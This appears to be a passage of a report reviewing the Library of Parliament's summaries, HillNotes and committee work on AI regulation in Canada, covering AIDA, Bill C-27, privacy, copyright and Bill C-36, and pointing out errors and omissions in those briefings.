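Others wanted AIDA to cover the government's own AI. The department replied that the *Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms* and the Directive on Automated Decision-Making already bound federal institutions, and that AIDA would apply to high-impact systems that companies sold to police, courts and health authorities. This left a gap for systems that governments built themselves. The directive is also a federal policy, so it does not cover provincial agencies' software.

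According to Law360's *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed AI legislation*, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association made 23 recommendations about parts of the bill and asked for stronger protection of privacy and equality. The amendments partly met this request by requiring cabinet to consider human rights before changing the list of high-impact uses, but they did not add any remedy for individuals. The digital rights group OpenMedia argued that the government had neglected its published commitment to support Indigenous data sovereignty, meaning Indigenous peoples' control over data about them. The department's guide does not address this.

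Businesses that developed AI systems feared being held responsible for what customers did with them after a sale, and the division of duties along the supply chain was a direct response to that concern. The department also said it had tried not to duplicate existing laws, which is why it left medical devices off the list.

### The end of the bill and the unrevised summary

Champagne told the committee that it was "pivotal that we pass AIDA now," because delay would leave AI systems unregulated for many more years. The committee held 34 meetings on Bill C-27, the last on 26 September 2024. It was still reviewing the bill clause by clause when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025 (Gowling WLG, 2025). The bill never reached report stage, and the AIDA amendments remained proposals. The government returned to privacy reform with Bill C-36 in June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables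 Bill C-36* (2026).

The Library does not appear to have updated its summary during this process. In June 2026, its web copy was still dated July 2022. There are two versions, both dated 12 July 2022, and the federal catalogue labels the earlier one "Preliminary version unedited." In that draft, Charland and colleagues pointed out only that "serious harm" was undefined. The edited version added the point about "material harm."

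This is probably because the Library revises its summaries when Parliament amends a bill, and the committee never sent an amended bill back to the House, so there was no new official text to summarize. But during the bill's last 13 months, members who relied on the summary would have read that regulations would define high-impact systems, with no mention of the seven classes that the minister had put before the committee. Parliament's web page for Bill C-27 still refers readers to the Library's summary.

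## Briefings and committee work from 2023 to 2026

The Library kept publishing short briefings on AI while Bill C-27 was before the House and after it died. At least three HillNotes from these years deal directly with AI. Analysts also supported committees, at least six of which studied AI in 2025 and 2026.

### Research funding and jobs

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, HillNotes published Kelsey Brennan's overview of AI research in Canada, which does not mention ChatGPT or generative AI. Much of the overview is about public funding. Canada launched the first national AI strategy in 2017 with $125 million, and the 2021 budget added $443.8 million over ten years. Stanford University ranked Canada fifth of 29 countries for AI research, development and economy in 2021.

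Some of the figures on results came from organizations with an interest in those results. Scale AI, a federally supported industry group, expected its projects to create more than 4,000 jobs and $9 billion in economic value by 2030, and Brennan repeated the forecast without comment. Brennan also cited a less flattering finding from the government's own analysis, that people working in AI tended to be highly educated, higher-income men from cities.

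Brennan cited a 2020 Statistics Canada paper that estimated about 10% of workers were at high risk of having their jobs transformed by automation. The risk was higher for people over 55, part-time workers, and those with low incomes or no postsecondary credentials. Brennan noted that the paper did not separate AI from other automation. This profile probably fits older kinds of automation better than generative AI, which can do much of the work of well-paid graduates.

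Brennan's short passage on governance wrongly includes the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act in a list of laws that governments had adopted and other tools they had established. In March 2023 the Act was still a proposal, and the European Parliament had not yet voted on it. It came into force on 1 August 2024, a date given in the Library's later HillNote on copyright. Charland and colleagues had correctly called it a proposal in 2022, so a reviewer could have caught the mistake by checking the Library's earlier work. Bill C-27 was at second reading at the time, and a member who trusted the list might have thought Canada was catching up with a European law already in force.

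### Privacy rules without AIDA

By May 2025, Bill C-27 had died and nothing had replaced it. Alexandra Savoie, who had co-written the Library's summary of the bill, described the remaining rules in HillNotes' *Privacy and Artificial Intelligence in Canada*. The *Privacy Act* of 1983 covers federal institutions, and PIPEDA covers businesses. Neither mentions AI, but both apply when someone uses an AI system to collect, use or disclose personal information. Savoie's example was Clearview AI, which collected images of faces from the internet to build facial recognition software. In 2021, the Privacy Commissioner found that this violated PIPEDA because the people pictured had not known about the collection or consented to it.

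Savoie wrote that PIPEDA applies across Canada except in Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec, which have similar laws. This is too simple, because PIPEDA still covers banks, airlines and other federally regulated businesses in those provinces, as well as personal information that businesses send across provincial or national borders. Many AI services send data across borders, so the exception is narrower than a member from Montréal or Calgary might have assumed.

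The only rules that Savoie described as written specifically for automated systems were in the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It binds federal institutions that use technology to assist or replace the judgment of human decision-makers. Before developing or buying such a system, an institution has to rate the likely impact of its decisions, from very low to very high, on:

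- the rights of individuals or communities;
- people's equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy;
- health or well-being;
- economic interests;
- the sustainability of an ecosystem.

Software that recommends which benefit claims to refuse, for example, should get a fairly high impact rating because a refusal could leave someone without an income. Depending on the level, the department using it may have to get a peer review, tell claimants in plain language that software played a part, keep a person involved in decisions, explain decisions and train its staff. Very high-impact decisions may need the Treasury Board's approval. Savoie's table lists these requirements without matching them to levels, so a member could not have used it to work out whether a person had to review each refusal.

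The directive is a weak safeguard because the department rates its own system and the Privacy Commissioner cannot investigate breaches of the directive itself. Savoie explained that Treasury Board directives are not legal obligations under the *Privacy Act*. The commissioner could investigate under the Act if the department misused a claimant's personal information, but not if it merely skipped the peer review. This was probably the HillNote's most useful point for legislators, because the government had cited the directive to defend leaving its own systems out of AIDA.

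The directive's current text is also worth checking. Dominic Rochon, the government's chief information officer, told the Senate social affairs committee in February 2026 that the government had updated it four times since 2019. The directive may not cover all government AI. At the House ethics committee that month, Conservative member Michael Barrett said a Canada Revenue Agency chatbot had cost $18 million and given wrong information 66% of the time. The directive's safeguards might not apply to a chatbot that only answers taxpayers' questions, because it does not seem to assist or replace a decision-maker.

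### Copyright

*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, Maxime-Olivier Thibodeau's HillNotes article of October 2025, is the most legally detailed of the three. It covers whether anyone owns what an AI system produces and whether developers may train systems on other people's work.

Ownership depends partly on originality. In *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that an original work must be more than a copy and must come from skill and judgment. The work need not be novel, but the effort behind it cannot be purely mechanical. Thibodeau thought this test was becoming hard to apply because AI can appear to show skill and judgment.

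Authorship is a further difficulty, because Canadian law requires the author to be human. If someone types a short request and receives a finished picture, the author might be that user, the programmer or the company that provides the system. The law recognizes joint authors when their contributions are not distinct, but Thibodeau did not say whether a user and a programmer would qualify. Thibodeau also did not explicitly mention the possibility that a work has no author, which would leave anyone free to copy it.

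Training AI models raises copyright questions about text and data mining, in which software analyzes large collections of material. The European Union permits this mining unless the copyright owner has expressly reserved the right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. It also requires developers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for respecting those reservations and to publish a summary of their training content. Thibodeau identified a practical flaw in this system because owners who do not know that developers might use their work may not know to opt out.

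Canada has no such exception. It has fair dealing, which permits some uses of a work for purposes that include research, private study, education, criticism and news reporting. A use for one of these purposes must also be fair, and courts consider six factors. Thibodeau listed them without applying them to AI, but they are easier to follow with an example, such as a company that copies whole novels to train a chatbot it plans to sell:

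| Factor | How it might apply to the company |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the dealing | Commercial, which counts against it |
| Character of the dealing | Mass copying counts against it, though the copies may stay inside the company |
| Amount of the dealing | Entire books |
| Alternatives to the dealing | Licensed or public-domain books might do |
| Nature of the work | Published fiction, for which owners can sell licences |
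| Effect of the dealing on the work | Harmful if the chatbot's output competes with the novels |

The company would probably argue that training is research, a purpose that the Supreme Court interpreted broadly in *CCH*. Thibodeau did not examine that argument, although it bears on whether developers need a new exception. Thibodeau also wrote that any new fair dealing exception for text and data mining would have to take the six factors into account. But those factors come from a court's reading of the existing statute, and Parliament could set a different test in a new provision.

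The HillNote is least reliable on American law. Thibodeau wrote that American courts had recently found, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, that training on copyrighted works without permission was fair use, the American counterpart of fair dealing. Both trial judges reached that result in June 2025, but with limits that the HillNote omits.

In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books and scanning books that Anthropic had bought were both fair use. He did not excuse the company for downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library, and left those claims for trial. In September 2025, before the HillNote appeared, Anthropic agreed to pay US$1.5 billion to settle them. The authors who sued had not alleged that the model gave users infringing copies of their books, so the ruling did not decide that issue.

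In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors had not produced enough evidence that its models would harm the market for their books. He stressed that the decision did not establish that Meta's training was lawful, and he expected training without permission to be illegal in many circumstances. Thibodeau warned that fair use differs from fair dealing, but not that the rulings were narrow even in the United States, so a member could easily have concluded that American courts had cleared the industry.

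Thibodeau was more helpful on Parliament's own role. The *Copyright Act* requires a parliamentary review every five years. The House industry committee finished the last one in June 2019 and recommended clarifying who owns computer-generated works. Counting from that date, the next review was due in June 2024 and was already more than a year late.

### Committee reports

Library analysts also draft committee reports, which name them near the front, but the recommendations are the members' own. The work can be rushed. In February 2026, Senator Rosemary Moodie, who chairs the social affairs committee, thanked its analysts for drafting a report on a bill unrelated to AI "within very short timelines."

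In April 2026, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage published *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on the Creative Industries*, with Liane Tanguay and Jed Chong as analysts. The committee had heard 43 witnesses over seven meetings the previous fall. Much of the report summarizes their views, with footnotes citing the testimony. Some witnesses called AI an "existential" threat to creators' livelihoods, while others warned that sweeping regulation could stifle innovation.

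The members then made 13 recommendations. They wanted developers to disclose their training data and to get creators' consent before training on their work. This would be stricter than the European system Thibodeau had described, because creators would not have to opt out. The members also wanted clear labels on AI-generated content, cultural experts on the government's AI advisory council, public investment in Canadian data infrastructure, and arts funding that supports human jobs.

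Some of the recommendations are hard to reconcile. The members asked the government to regulate "the harmful outcomes of AI, not the technology itself," but mandatory labels and consent for training would apply whether or not anyone had been harmed. They also asked that the *Copyright Act* apply to AI-generated content "to guarantee copyright protection." This could mean protecting artists from AI output or giving copyright to the output itself. In a later recommendation, they asked for the advisory council to work out how much human involvement copyright should require. Conservative members added a supplementary opinion.

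The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology issued a broader interim report in 2026, which three Library analysts helped draft. Between February and May, the committee held six meetings and heard 29 witnesses. It made seven recommendations, on AI literacy, adoption, inclusion, preparing the labour market, data sovereignty, AI that reflects Canadian values, and regulation.

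The senators' most ambitious recommendation was to urgently create a comprehensive legal framework for regulating AI. It would require testing before companies release AI systems and follow the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. A regulator at arm's length from government would enforce the rules, which would avoid the main objection to AIDA's Commissioner. Pre-release testing is hard to reconcile with the heritage committee's preference for regulating outcomes. Library analysts worked on both reports, so the difference illustrates how much the committee members, rather than the analysts, determine the conclusions.

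The senators also heard warnings from many experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, that AI approaching superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. None of the three HillNotes mentions this threat. The committee listed emergency planning for it as a topic for later study. Its final report is due by 31 December 2026.

The interim report has a flaw much like Brennan's. It suggests looking for inspiration to legislation elsewhere, including California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, but does not mention that the state's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. A footnote on how the federal and provincial governments divide responsibility for AI also repeats a sentence from Brennan's HillNote almost word for word, apart from a phrase about trade secrets. The reuse did no harm here because the division of powers had not changed, but mistakes could spread in the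 same way.

The House ethics committee also agreed in September 2025 to study the challenges of AI and its regulation. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, appeared before it on 5 February 2026. Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois member, said this followed ten requests to appear. He pressed Solomon about the government's use of AI to analyze 11,300 public submissions on its AI strategy. Solomon confirmed that the government had used AI, and said the work had taken eight days instead of eight months and the AI summaries had not determined the outcome.

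The House industry committee held its last meeting on AI in strategic industries on 16 June 2026 and was expected to report in the fall, according to Giuliani, a student volunteer with the campaign group Mines Action Canada. Giuliani complained that autonomous weapons had come up only once, when the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio testified. Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law, told the committee that a national body could coordinate AI regulation between Ottawa and the provinces. In February 2026, the House science committee was also studying AI, and the Senate human rights committee was examining AI's effects on vulnerable groups and the right to work. It is unclear whether either House committee had reported by early December 2026.

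### Bill C-36

Solomon introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. According to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), it is the third attempt in six years to reform private-sector privacy law and, like its predecessors, would replace Part 1 of PIPEDA with a new law based largely on consent. The bill has no equivalent of AIDA. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* described this as a deliberate choice to separate privacy reform from AI regulation.

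| Subject | Bill C-27 | Bill C-36 |
|---|---|---|
| AI law | AIDA | None |
| Privacy regulator for business | Privacy Commissioner | New Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission |
| Special tribunal | Yes | No |
| Automated decisions that people can ask about | Those with a significant impact | Those with a legal or similarly significant effect |
| Using data without consent for a "legitimate interest" | Collection and use | Collection, use and disclosure |

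The rules on automated decisions are the part of C-36 closest to AI regulation. If a bank's software turned down someone's loan application, the applicant could ask what kinds of personal information it used, where the information came from and which factors mattered most. The applicant could also write to an employee with the power to review the decision. Gowling WLG considers the new threshold higher than the one in C-27, so fewer decisions would qualify. The loss of AIDA's preventive duties matters more, because C-36 mainly helps people after a decision has been made about them.

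C-36 also depends on Bill C-34, which covers social media and chatbots and would create the commission that enforces both laws. The Privacy Commissioner would lose responsibility for businesses. If C-34 failed, Parliament would presumably have to amend C-36 or find it another regulator.

The bill had made no progress by the end of the summer. The House rose three days after the bill's introduction and was due back on 21 September. Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, described the bill on 19 September as waiting for the fall session. It is unclear whether second-reading debate has begun since then.

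The Library has probably published a legislative summary of Bill C-36. On 27 July 2026, Parliament's web page for the bill, Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), listed no legislative summary as available. By 25 August, Parliament's data file for the bill listed a full one. That entry does not prove publication, which can be checked in the Library's own collection. The July page also wrongly listed no similar bills from earlier Parliaments, so a reader relying on it could miss the Library's summary of Bill C-27, which explains earlier versions of many of the same privacy rules.
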